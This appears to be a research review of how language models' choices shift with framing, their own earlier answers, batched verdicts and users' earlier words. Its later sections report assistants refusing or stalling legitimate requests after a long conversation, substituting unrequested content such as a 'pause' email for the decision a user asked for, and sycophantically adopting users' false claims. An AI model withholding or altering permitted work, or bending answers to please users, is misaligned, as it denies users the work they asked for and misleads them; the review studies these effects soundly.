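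Wang and colleagues tested whether the formula of prospect theory fits the choices of five small open models across 35 lotteries. The formula has one number for diminishing sensitivity, one for how heavily losses count relative to gains (the loss weight) and one for how far the chooser overweights small probabilities. Each model answered each lottery 256 times. By the researchers' own standard, the formula fitted three of the five models reasonably well. The fitted loss weights were 0.01, 0.01, 0.57, 1.21 and 1.91, compared with 2.63 for people in an earlier study with the same lotteries. Wang and colleagues never described the same outcome in two ways, so their study can't show whether wording reverses a choice.

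They then replaced the percentages with expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful". To match words to numbers, they offered each model a choice between a chance of $100 given as a percentage and one described in words, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each option equally often. The results varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-32B treated "likely" as a 65% chance, while Qwen2.5-7B treated it as about 5%, lower than the 20% it gave to "unlikely".

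The fitted numbers changed a lot when words replaced percentages. Mistral 7B's loss weight was 0.57 with percentages, but ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 across four versions that used words in different places. The loss weight of the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, varied less, from 0.95 to 2.01. Some of this variation probably comes from the method. The researchers used the closest available pair of expressions, not an exact match, and only seven of the 35 lotteries mix gains with losses. Their formula also has no separate number for decisiveness, so a model that only becomes more erratic can appear to have changed its attitude to losses.

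Payne's results are therefore evidence about which way a model's choices shift in particular stories, and Wang and colleagues' results are about whether one set of numbers can summarise a model. Both could be right, because a model may take more risks when a question describes losses and still have no loss weight stable enough to predict its next choice.

Other attempts to fit the formula support this reading. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of prospect theory fitted the choices of eight out of nine models better than the alternatives, but the loss weights ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. This resembles the weak loss aversion that Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3 models. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the best-fitting formula added a general tendency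 to accept or avoid gambles regardless of the amounts. These results are compatible with strong effects of gain and loss wording, which require only diminishing sensitivity and a movable starting point.

The estimates are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For GPT-5.1, Ge and colleagues' best estimate for the curve of diminishing sensitivity was 0.87, which lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. A value below 1 means each further dollar matters less than the last, and a value above 1 means it matters more, so the estimate and the interval describe the same choices in opposite ways. This is not surprising with only three pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues advise readers to rely on the broad patterns.

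### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues examined whether these effects disappear as models improve. They gave sixteen classic questions to twelve models from four companies, comparing a leading model in each family with an older one and a smaller one. Six questions were about preferences, including the gain and loss pair, and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a coin that has landed heads several times is due to land tails.

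On belief questions, the leading models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older ones. On preference questions, they gave rational answers 23 points less often and typical human answers 27 points more often. Larger models differed from smaller ones in a similar way, although the increase in human answers to preference questions was not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the most extreme pattern, giving mostly rational answers to each of the ten belief questions and mostly human answers to five of the six preference questions.

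*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* found a similar split in a separate experiment. Models looked at images unrelated to the payoffs and then chose between a safe investment and a risky one. Positive images made them choose the risky investment 16.8 points more often but barely changed their estimates of the probability that it was a good one.

Differences in the models tested explain much of the apparent conflict between the trend toward human preferences and the finding that reasoning models follow expected payoffs. Bini and colleagues' models all date from 2022 to 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Even their "newer" models are older than the conversational models in Ge and colleagues' study, so the trend ends before the shift to reasoning models, which matters most in that study. The comparison by size is also imperfect because it treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although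 GPT-4o is newer and scores slightly higher on a standard test of knowledge.

The two studies also define rationality differently. Ge and colleagues judge choices by expected payoff, so they count taking a certain $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000 as irrational. Bini and colleagues allow for caution, and in the 1979 pair they count a response as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. A consistently cautious model would therefore look rational to Bini and colleagues but irrational to Ge and colleagues. Giving the 1979 pair to current reasoning models, with new amounts and a new story, would be a better test than either study of whether the reversal still occurs. Payne's results for o3 suggest that it might.

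Simple instructions did little to remove the human pattern. When Bini and colleagues told models to think as rational investors, rational answers to the preference questions rose by only about 4 points. On the three questions about prospect theory, they also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning to avoid those mistakes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points compared with the simple instruction. The models may have treated the description of human behavior as a guide to the expected answer, despite the warning.

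### A reference point from earlier in the conversation

All these tests put the reference point in the question itself. In the 1979 pair, you have received $1,000 or $2,000, and Payne's coach reads that the team is tied or behind. Bini and colleagues put both versions of the pair in one prompt, but told the models to treat them as separate. Wang and colleagues kept up to 15 earlier decisions in the prompt to imitate a human session, but did not test whether those decisions affected the next one.

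In an ordinary conversation, the assistant may have to work out the reference point itself. Suppose one user mentions early on that they expect a $1,000 bonus, and another mentions expecting $2,000. Several messages later, each says their employer has offered a choice between $1,500 for certain and a coin flip for either $1,000 or $2,000, and asks which to take. The question doesn't mention gains or losses, but $1,500 is $500 more than the first user expected and $500 less than the second expected.

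If the assistant recommended the certain $1,500 to the user who had expected $1,000 and the coin flip to the user who had expected $2,000, it would reproduce the 1979 reversal with a reference point set by the conversation. The experimenter would need to specify that neither user has made plans for the money, since someone who has already committed to a $2,000 purchase has a practical reason to gamble.

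## Do a model's own earlier answers hold it to them?

An assistant's own earlier answers can also act as a reference point. People tend to stand by their choices and to remember the chosen option as better than it was, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Language models show something like it on factual questions, where they are much less likely to change an answer when it is visible in the transcript. There is less evidence about preferences. Models also repeat behaviours such as refusing requests, but much of that repetition seems to happen because the questions are similar rather than because of the earlier answers.

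### One question, asked twice

The cleanest experiment is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open Google model, about the latitudes of 2,000 cities. Each question offered two answers, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees, and the model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

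They then sent the question again, followed by the model's first answer and a new message. In half of the conditions, the model could see its first answer. In the other half, they replaced the answer's letter with "xx", so the model had no record of its first choice.

The new message described advice from a fictional second language model and gave that model's accuracy, from 50% (no better than a coin flip) to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was also "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer, which could differ from its first.

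Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The averages conceal large differences between the types of advice:

| Advice | Changed answer, first answer shown | Changed answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None ("xx") | 0% | about 12% |
| Agrees with the first answer | 0% | close to 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 39.2% | 85.0% |
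| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% is what the other figures in its column imply.)

The first row is the cleanest test because the two conditions differ only in whether Gemma's earlier answer was visible. Gemma gave a different answer about one time in eight, partly by chance, when the earlier answer was hidden, and never when it was visible.

Giving the same answer twice isn't a fault in itself. The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence by recording the probability it gave to each option. Without advice, Gemma had no new information, so its confidence in its first answer should have stayed the same. It did on average when that answer was hidden, but it rose by 21 percentage points when the answer was visible.

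### Is the model just copying?

The model might be copying the letter it finds in the transcript. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched away from the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, and from its own correct answer in 8.8%.

This rules out blind copying, but not a weaker tendency to keep a visible answer. Gemma still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although the advice may have contributed to that. If a visible answer gets a bonus, like the default in Salant and Rubinstein's hotel example, the model will usually drop it when it is plainly wrong and keep it when the options are close, which would fit both experiments.

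The model might also give more weight to anything in its context than to what it learned in training. The researchers therefore invented cities and put the latitudes of 400 of them in the prompt, so that all the evidence was in the context. The difference remained. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden.

In one control, the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, about the same as the 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when the answer is its own.

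The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have led Gemma to ignore that model's answer. Even so, the result is hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence. Gemma's earlier answer came from knowledge it still has, so it adds almost no new evidence. Another model's answer is a second opinion and should count for at least as much, but it had no detectable effect.

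*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) found a related pattern in six open models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that came from the user. This makes it more likely that Gemma's behaviour depends on who gave the answer and not only on the wording of one prompt.

### Too stubborn and too easily persuaded

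Gemma also gave way too easily when the advice contradicted it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new confidence in A as

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The model should therefore become less confident but keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, a reaction of that size would cut the model's confidence to 0.37 and make it switch to B. After supporting advice, Gemma's confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

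Gemma even followed contrary advice when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, although such advice contained no information and Gemma should have ignored it. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

The two errors partly cancel out. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average about 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was visible. Hiding the answer removed the choice-supportive bias but made the model more vulnerable to bad advice.

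A larger Gemma model, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change an answer they could see. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the rate of change fell from 42.6% to 18.1%, so reasoning did not remove the effect. GPT-4o was the most easily persuaded. Showing its first answer cut its rate of change from 35.2% to 0.7% when it received no advice, but only from 87.9% to 83.8% after contrary advice. The advice was attributed to a language model, so the results do not show how these models respond to pressure from a user's opinions.

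### Questions without a right answer

These were all questions of fact or arithmetic, so each had a correct answer. A model's answer about a latitude expresses a belief, and if the model sticks to it, we can compare its confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes. A hotel recommendation may have no correct answer to compare it with, and a user might prefer an assistant that doesn't change its recommendation every time they ask.

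Zhuang, Cao and colleagues come closer to testing preferences in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. They adapted tasks from research on people, using up to five scenarios and 19 models. In human studies of this kind, people who choose between two options later attribute more of the good features to the one they chose. The researchers found that models' memories and evaluations could also favour the option they had chosen.

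Kumaran and colleagues' design would work for preferences with few changes. A model would choose between two hotels close in value, then choose again with its first pick visible, hidden or attributed to another model. The first answer should be just the letter of the chosen hotel, with no arguments for it.

### The essay experiment

Text that an assistant wrote on request can also influence its later opinions. Psychologists study this effect in people through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is harmful and, instead of quitting, thinks of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes. A person who agrees to write an essay against their own view often moves toward the essay's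 position afterwards, especially if they feel they chose to write it.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated subject. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge, on four questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia. In the larger of their two studies, with 900 conversations, they ordered a particular essay in half of the prompts. In the other half, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful to the researchers.

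GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after writing a positive essay about him and less favourably after writing a negative one. The ratings differed by 1.76 standard deviations when the prompt ordered the essay and by 2.32 when it offered a choice, so about three-quarters of the gap remained without a choice. When people are ordered to write such an essay, most of the effect usually disappears.

Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay itself could explain part of the result, because text that praises someone makes further praise more likely. They argue that this "context window effect" can't explain why offering GPT-4o a choice made a difference. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice either. They infer from this that GPT-4o has something that functions like a self, but they don't claim that it is conscious.

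The inference seems too strong. The offer of a choice is also text in the context, so it could have an effect even if the explanation is purely textual. People who volunteer to praise a politician usually like that politician more than people ordered to do so, and a model trained on human writing could have learned this. The effect sizes, which Lehr and colleagues describe as larger than any found in people, are also less impressive than they look. They divide the shift by the spread of the answers, and repeated runs of one model usually vary less than different people do.

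A published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, similarly argues that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's answers, and that explaining these effects doesn't require a sense of self. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human and present new data against their critics' evidence. Both sides agree that GPT-4o's ratings moved after it wrote the essay, but they disagree about why.

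### Refusals that follow refusals

Carryover is a broader form of this influence, in which a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in later turns. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured it for refusing a request, giving a false answer and deferring to the user's stated view. They tested three open models in 100 conversations per dataset, built from existing questions ordered so that each resembled the one before.

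They classified every reply by whether it showed the behaviour, then counted how often the model moved from one state to the other. The results form a two-state transition matrix. This one shows the average for the open models on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests:

| | Next reply refuses | Next reply doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After a reply that didn't refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

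The trace of the matrix is the sum of the two chances of staying in the same state, here 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, both rows would be identical and the trace would be 1. For example, a model that refuses 60% of requests whatever came before would have 0.60 and 0.40 in each row, giving a trace of 0.60 + 0.40 = 1. The amount above 1 is the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after any other reply, here 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57.

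The trace averaged 1.31 across the six datasets. It was highest for the two sets of refusals, at 1.57 and 1.59, and lowest for the two sets of trivia questions, at 1.12 and 1.13. GPT-5 scored between 1.02 and 1.23 on trivia and deference, and Claude Opus 4.5 between 0.99 and 1.40. The researchers did not test refusals in these two models because the companies' filters could interfere.

A high chance of repeating a behaviour isn't enough to show carryover. On one trivia set, the models gave a false answer 74% of the time after another false answer, but they also did so 62% of the time after a correct answer, because the questions were hard.

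### Could similar questions explain the pattern?

The conversations put similar questions next to each other, so one refusal may follow another only because both requests were dangerous. This could produce a high trace even if the conversation history had no effect on the model's answers.

The trace can be high even when a model's earlier replies have no influence on its later ones. For example, a model might refuse 90% of questions about weapons and 10% of questions about cooking, in conversations that each stick to one subject, with half about each. After a refusal, there is a 90% chance that the conversation is about weapons, so the chance of another refusal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same calculation, the chance of another answer after an answer is also 0.82. The trace is therefore 1.64, higher than either of the results for refusals.

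Simhi and colleagues ran two relevant tests. When they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, the average trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and the traces for the two sets of refusals fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They interpret this to mean that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing. That is possible, but we would also expect this fall if the similarity between neighbouring questions had caused most of the original pattern.

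The other test kept the question fixed and compared how one model, Llama 3.1 8B, replied after different earlier replies. The trace for each dataset is the sum of the two probabilities of repeating the previous state. It was 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal datasets, 1.20 and 1.13 for the two deference datasets, and 1.03 for both trivia datasets. All are above 1, so the earlier conversation seemed to matter. But the average is only about 1.10, and the refusal traces are far below 1.57 and 1.59. The comparison with those higher figures is approximate because they average three models and come from a larger pool of questions.

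Even this test does not separate the effect of the earlier reply from that of the earlier request. A request the model has just refused was probably more dangerous than one it has just helped with, and the request itself could make the model more cautious. A direct test would keep the earlier request the same and change only the reply. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not establish causation.

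### Is the model trapped?

Simhi and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. When a model begins a reply, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. The researchers averaged the arrows for replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages.

The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, depending on the model and dataset, and between 6 and 14 degrees for false answers. Datasets with larger angles tended to have higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). The researchers call this a "geometric trap", because a model that has just refused would have to turn through a large angle to start helping.

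The shuffled conversations make that explanation doubtful. The large angles hardly changed, but the traces fell almost to 1, so the models moved easily between refusing and helping. A large angle shows that a network represents the two behaviours very differently, but that difference doesn't necessarily keep the network in either state.

### After a run of verdicts

Companies use language models to review code, moderate comments and grade essays, and often process many items in a single conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts affect later ones, using 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each test item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which Temkit had arranged to be mostly "yes", mostly "no"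 or evenly split.

Temkit ran each version ten times and compared the most common answers. Adding a history changed the verdict in 15.3% of comparisons. Verdicts changed most often for code reviews (29%), compared with 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance probably explains only a small part of these changes, since repeated answers to the same item in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time.

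The direction of the change is unclear because Temkit's formula and text contradict each other. The formula takes the probability of the most common answer in the history and subtracts that answer's probability in a fresh conversation. After mostly "no" verdicts, the average was −0.113, which by this formula means "no" became about 11 percentage points less likely. But the text describes the result as a push toward "no".

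The models follow their earlier verdicts if the text is right, but if the formula is right, they become more lenient after any history, and most of all after a run of rejections. A borderline piece of code might look better after ten terrible ones. The earlier items would then act as a reference point, but the effect would be the opposite of sticking to an earlier answer.

Some of Temkit's other results fit the formula better. In code reviews, both kinds of one-sided history raised the probability of "yes" for two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B. Temkit also lists five rude or inflammatory comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected every time in a fresh conversation and approved every time after mostly "no" verdicts. These results cover only a few models and items, so the study is good evidence that earlier verdicts change later ones but poor evidence about the direction of the change.

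Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Temkit did not test fewer than five, so a single verdict might be enough. In at least one exception, the word probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B moved further after fifty verdicts than after five.

Temkit also reports that five one-sided verdicts have the same effect wherever they appear among 45 balanced ones, with an average shift between 0.36 and 0.39 at every position. But the five one-sided verdicts may have added nothing to the shift, because fifty balanced verdicts alone produced shifts of 0.30 and 0.45 in the same two models.

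The shifts seem to depend partly on the history consisting of verdicts. When Temkit replaced the fifty balanced verdicts with trivia questions and answers, the shifts fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Length alone therefore explains only part of the effect.

History also had a greater effect on items the models were unsure about. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points for the most uncertain items and 4.1 for items that got the same verdict every time in a fresh conversation. If a company uses a model as a judge, the verdicts on borderline cases are therefore the most likely to depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

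### Starting a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy is to give each item its own conversation, which Temkit recommends whenever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. This costs more than processing items in a batch, because the instructions must be sent again with each one.

Mixing the items takes less effort, but the evidence for it is weak. In a follow-up, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, either sorted from good to bad or alternating between good and bad. Temkit found that "no" became steadily more common in the sorted order but not in the alternating one. That proves little, because the bad items came last in the sorted order and deserved a "no". The average shift from the answers given in fresh conversations was larger in the alternating order, at about 12 percentage points versus less than 2 in the sorted one.

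Fresh conversations are harder to use with agents, because agents need to know what they have already done. Temkit cites work by Wan and colleagues, who coined the term "conversational inertia" for a related problem in agents and proposed ways to reduce it. An agent planning a trip needs to remember that it has booked a flight, but it may not need to remember that it preferred the Alder to the Birch before it learned about the Alder's cancellation fee.

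One compromise is to start a new conversation with the facts but without the earlier recommendation. The software could pass on the prices, the user's requirements and any bookings, but leave out the assistant's choice of hotel. Someone would have to check the summary, since an assistant that had already chosen the Alder may list mostly facts that favour it.

If the earlier answer has to stay in the context, presenting it as someone else's may reduce its influence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved a model's answer into the user's turn before asking how confident the model was, and the model became considerably less overconfident. They didn't test choices between products, where an assistant might defer to a recommendation that seems to come from the user.

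## Do the user's earlier words shift what the assistant prefers?

The user's earlier messages are also part of the transcript, and they often change what an assistant recommends or does. Users want much of this influence. It is harder to defend when it shifts the assistant's own judgement toward the user's opinions, or when it comes from conversation unrelated to the question.

### A rule, an opinion and a mood

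In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) describes a case found among public posts about AI assistants. A programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant followed the earlier rule and declined, and Yang reports that the programmer was delighted. The earlier words were an instruction, and the assistant served the user by following it. If the assistant wrote the class once the rule was deleted from the transcript, that would confirm that it had declined because of the rule.

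In sycophancy, the assistant's judgement moves toward an opinion the user has voiced, by more than the opinion deserves. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose them. In a debate about whether apps may sell precise location data, one participant wrote that it "feels dystopian". GPT-4o agreed that it can feel intrusive and moved toward the participant's side, although the participant had offered a feeling and no argument. To find out whether the model was deferring to the user, an experimenter could attribute the same remark to a stranger. (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that the word traditionally implies calculated insincerity. Here it describes only the behaviour.)

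Sometimes the conversation only sets a tone or topic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), models endorsed dubious claims about 2 percentage points more often after a long conversation with somebody other than the current user. A long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The conversation contained no instructions or evidence about the new question. It fits Salant and Rubinstein's broader idea of a frame, but it wasn't a reference point in the narrow sense, because a tone is not an option or level to compare others with.

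### Preferences the user has withdrawn

A stated preference works as an instruction until the user changes it. In Guo and colleagues' placement test, Qwen2.5-7B returned to withdrawn preferences more often when a mention of them, labelled as history, was near the question, while GPT-4o never returned to them.

GPT-4o never answered with the old preference when it was labeled, but did so in 19% of conversations when the preference came up again near the question without a label. When the question specified that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.7%, but Qwen's fell from 12.3% to 7.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the clarification may have drawn Qwen's attention to the old choices.

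These errors look more like picking the wrong entry from a list than judging options against an old standard. In a simpler version of the task, 331 of Qwen's 333 wrong answers were earlier values of the item in question. Qwen also still had information about the current preference when it gave an old one. In those cases, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state assigned the current preference an average probability of 85%.

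A choice without a correct answer would be a better test of whether an old preference affects judgement. Suppose a user wants a hotel near the station for a meeting, then writes that the meeting is cancelled and location no longer matters. If the assistant still picks the hotel near the station more often than for a user who never mentioned the station, the withdrawn preference still has an effect. The experimenter should also let the assistant write its own answer. On another set of preference questions, 82.1% of Qwen's wrong answers repeated an old preference in this format, compared with 29.4% in multiple choice, although its accuracy was nearly the same.

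### When a new instruction contradicts the conversation

A user's earlier words can also make an assistant resist what the user wants now. Yang tested six models in ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee four months earlier. The executive stood by the decision in one version, wavered but kept returning to it in another, and came to see it as a mistake in a third.

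The executive then reversed course without giving a reason. After the first two versions, the executive requested an email offering Alex full reinstatement. After the third, the executive requested an announcement of an external search, which would rule out Alex's return. Yang ran each model on each version 15 times, and also checked whether the documents the models did write contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

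| Model | Wrote the document | Documents with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

The models withheld the document in 73 of 270 runs (27%). When five of them received the same requests in a new conversation, they wrote all 130 documents. Yang could no longer access Gemini for this check. Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider first, while Kimi mostly refused outright.

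Claude's behaviour comes closest to treating the user's earlier position as a reference point. It withheld 28 of 30 reinstatement offers after conversations that opposed reinstatement, and 13 of 15 search announcements after conversations that favoured it. Whether the user had changed position seems to have mattered more to Claude's choices than the direction of the change. Kimi withheld 18 of the 30 offers but only one announcement, and GLM withheld 11 offers and no announcements, so their choices also seem to have depended on the outcome for Alex.

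Claude may have taken the earlier conversation as evidence that the new request was hasty. A human assistant might also question the request if someone argued for a decision for ten rounds and then reversed it without explanation. Yang notes that the experiment didn't test what happens when the user explains the change. If Claude wrote the email once the executive mentioned, for example, that Alex's replacement had resigned, it had probably treated the unexplained reversal as a warning sign. If it still withheld the email, it would seem more likely that Claude was holding the user to the earlier position.

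Each model also wrote its own side of the conversation, so it may have been sticking to its own earlier advice. Replacing that advice with neutral replies while keeping the executive's messages unchanged would separate the two influences.

GPT-5.5 wrote every document, even though the earlier conversation had given it grounds to object. When the executive next asked whether there was anything else to consider, 268 of the 270 responses took a position based on the earlier discussion, including all 45 from GPT-5.5. The models differed mainly in whether they acted on such a position without being asked.

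In a second scenario, a founder talked through a plan to take a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses contained an email announcing that decision. 45 contained no email, and 36 contained an email announcing something else, such as a pause or delay. GPT-5.4, which stood in for GPT-5.5, announced something else in 13 of its 15 emails, so a model that complies in one scenario may not comply in another.

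People often let such a substitution through. Yang asked 360 participants to cancel an imaginary investment with the help of a scripted assistant. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and 45 of those 60 sent it. Afterwards, 11 of the 45 still said their intention was to cancel.

### Does the model believe the user or try to please them?

A user's opinion is also evidence, so a model could adopt a false one by giving it too much weight, without seeking the user's approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took factual questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

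The models often adopted the user's wrong answer, but they did so far more often when the same answer came from a source that seemed credible, such as an expert or a reference work. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. We would expect these results if the models treated the claims as evidence. But an unsupported claim influenced them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

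Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions. But both prompts stated that only factual correctness would count toward the score, which weakens this as evidence that the models weren't trying to please the user. A habit of agreement learned in training could also persist when the user won't see the answer.

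Claude Opus 5 adopted other positions less often than Sonnet 5, whether they came from the user (21% of the time, compared with 78%) or a credible source (27%, compared with 98%). On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source supplied the correct answer. The credibility of the source also made less difference to Opus (6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet). A test that measured only agreement with the user would have made Opus look much less sycophantic, without showing that it also rarely adopted a credible source's position.

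The two kinds of influence also depend on some of the same model parameters. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 parameters that supported agreement with mistaken users and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A second search, using only claims from reliable sources, found about a third of the same parameters, while repeating the original search with new examples found 70% to 85% of them. The overlap is therefore substantial but far from complete.

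*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a model registers a user's opinion several processing layers before it retrieves its answer, and that the opinion biases this retrieval. The opinion therefore seems to affect which answer the model finds, not just how politely it phrases one.

On factual questions, the assistant mostly seems to treat the user's words as evidence and give them too much weight. This may not explain flattery or approval of a user's conduct, since Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces them.

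### Saved profiles and old chats

In the studies of sycophancy about facts, the user states an opinion on the question itself. An assistant with a memory feature may also have weeks of unrelated chats or a profile based on them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

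The table shows the rate without history, then the change in percentage points with each kind of history. The unrelated chats were synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, and contained no information about the user.

| Model | No history | Unrelated chats | User's own chats | User's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no clear change | +2 | +33 |
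| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The profiles had the largest effect, but the prompt that supplied them also told the model to personalise its answer. Some models may have taken this as an instruction to be kind. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with an empty profile would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction.

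For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated chats shifted the assistant's preferences almost as much as the user's own chats did, even though the unrelated chats couldn't have been evidence about whether the user behaved badly. The results for Llama are less reliable, because the researchers had to discard 55% of its unrelated chats and 38% of the user's own after it began to produce gibberish.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the effects of giving models the right user's profile and the wrong user's, which Jain and colleagues did not do. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user, and counted how often a model endorsed a claim it should have questioned. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The wrong user's profile made little difference, so the effect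 depends on whether the profile matches the message.

Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97 when a long technical conversation separated it from the message.

A matching profile might sometimes be evidence for what a user says. If a user claims to be good at managing money, a profile that mentions a career in accounting makes the claim more plausible. The messages included factual and moral claims as well as claims about the users themselves, so comparing these groups would help test whether this explains the increase in agreement. A profile can't make a false claim about chemistry true, so if it raised agreement with such claims as much as with claims about the user, this explanation would be wrong.

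Chat history affected political answers differently. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain a policy the US government could adopt on subjects such as healthcare or immigration, and the students rated how well each answer matched their views. Adding a student's chats didn't improve the match on average. Ratings rose only when the model could infer the student's politics, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The models seem to have used the chats as evidence about the user. It's less clear whether they should, since nobody had asked for a policy they would like.

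### Opinions that move over many turns

Jiang and colleagues measured how much people and GPT-4o changed each other's opinions. Their 266 participants either read a statement against their view on one of 50 controversial topics or debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. In half of the debates, GPT-4o also had the participant's profile, including their initial opinion. People who debated changed their minds barely more than those who read the statement. GPT-4o's opinion shifted by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale without the profile and 1.48 with it.

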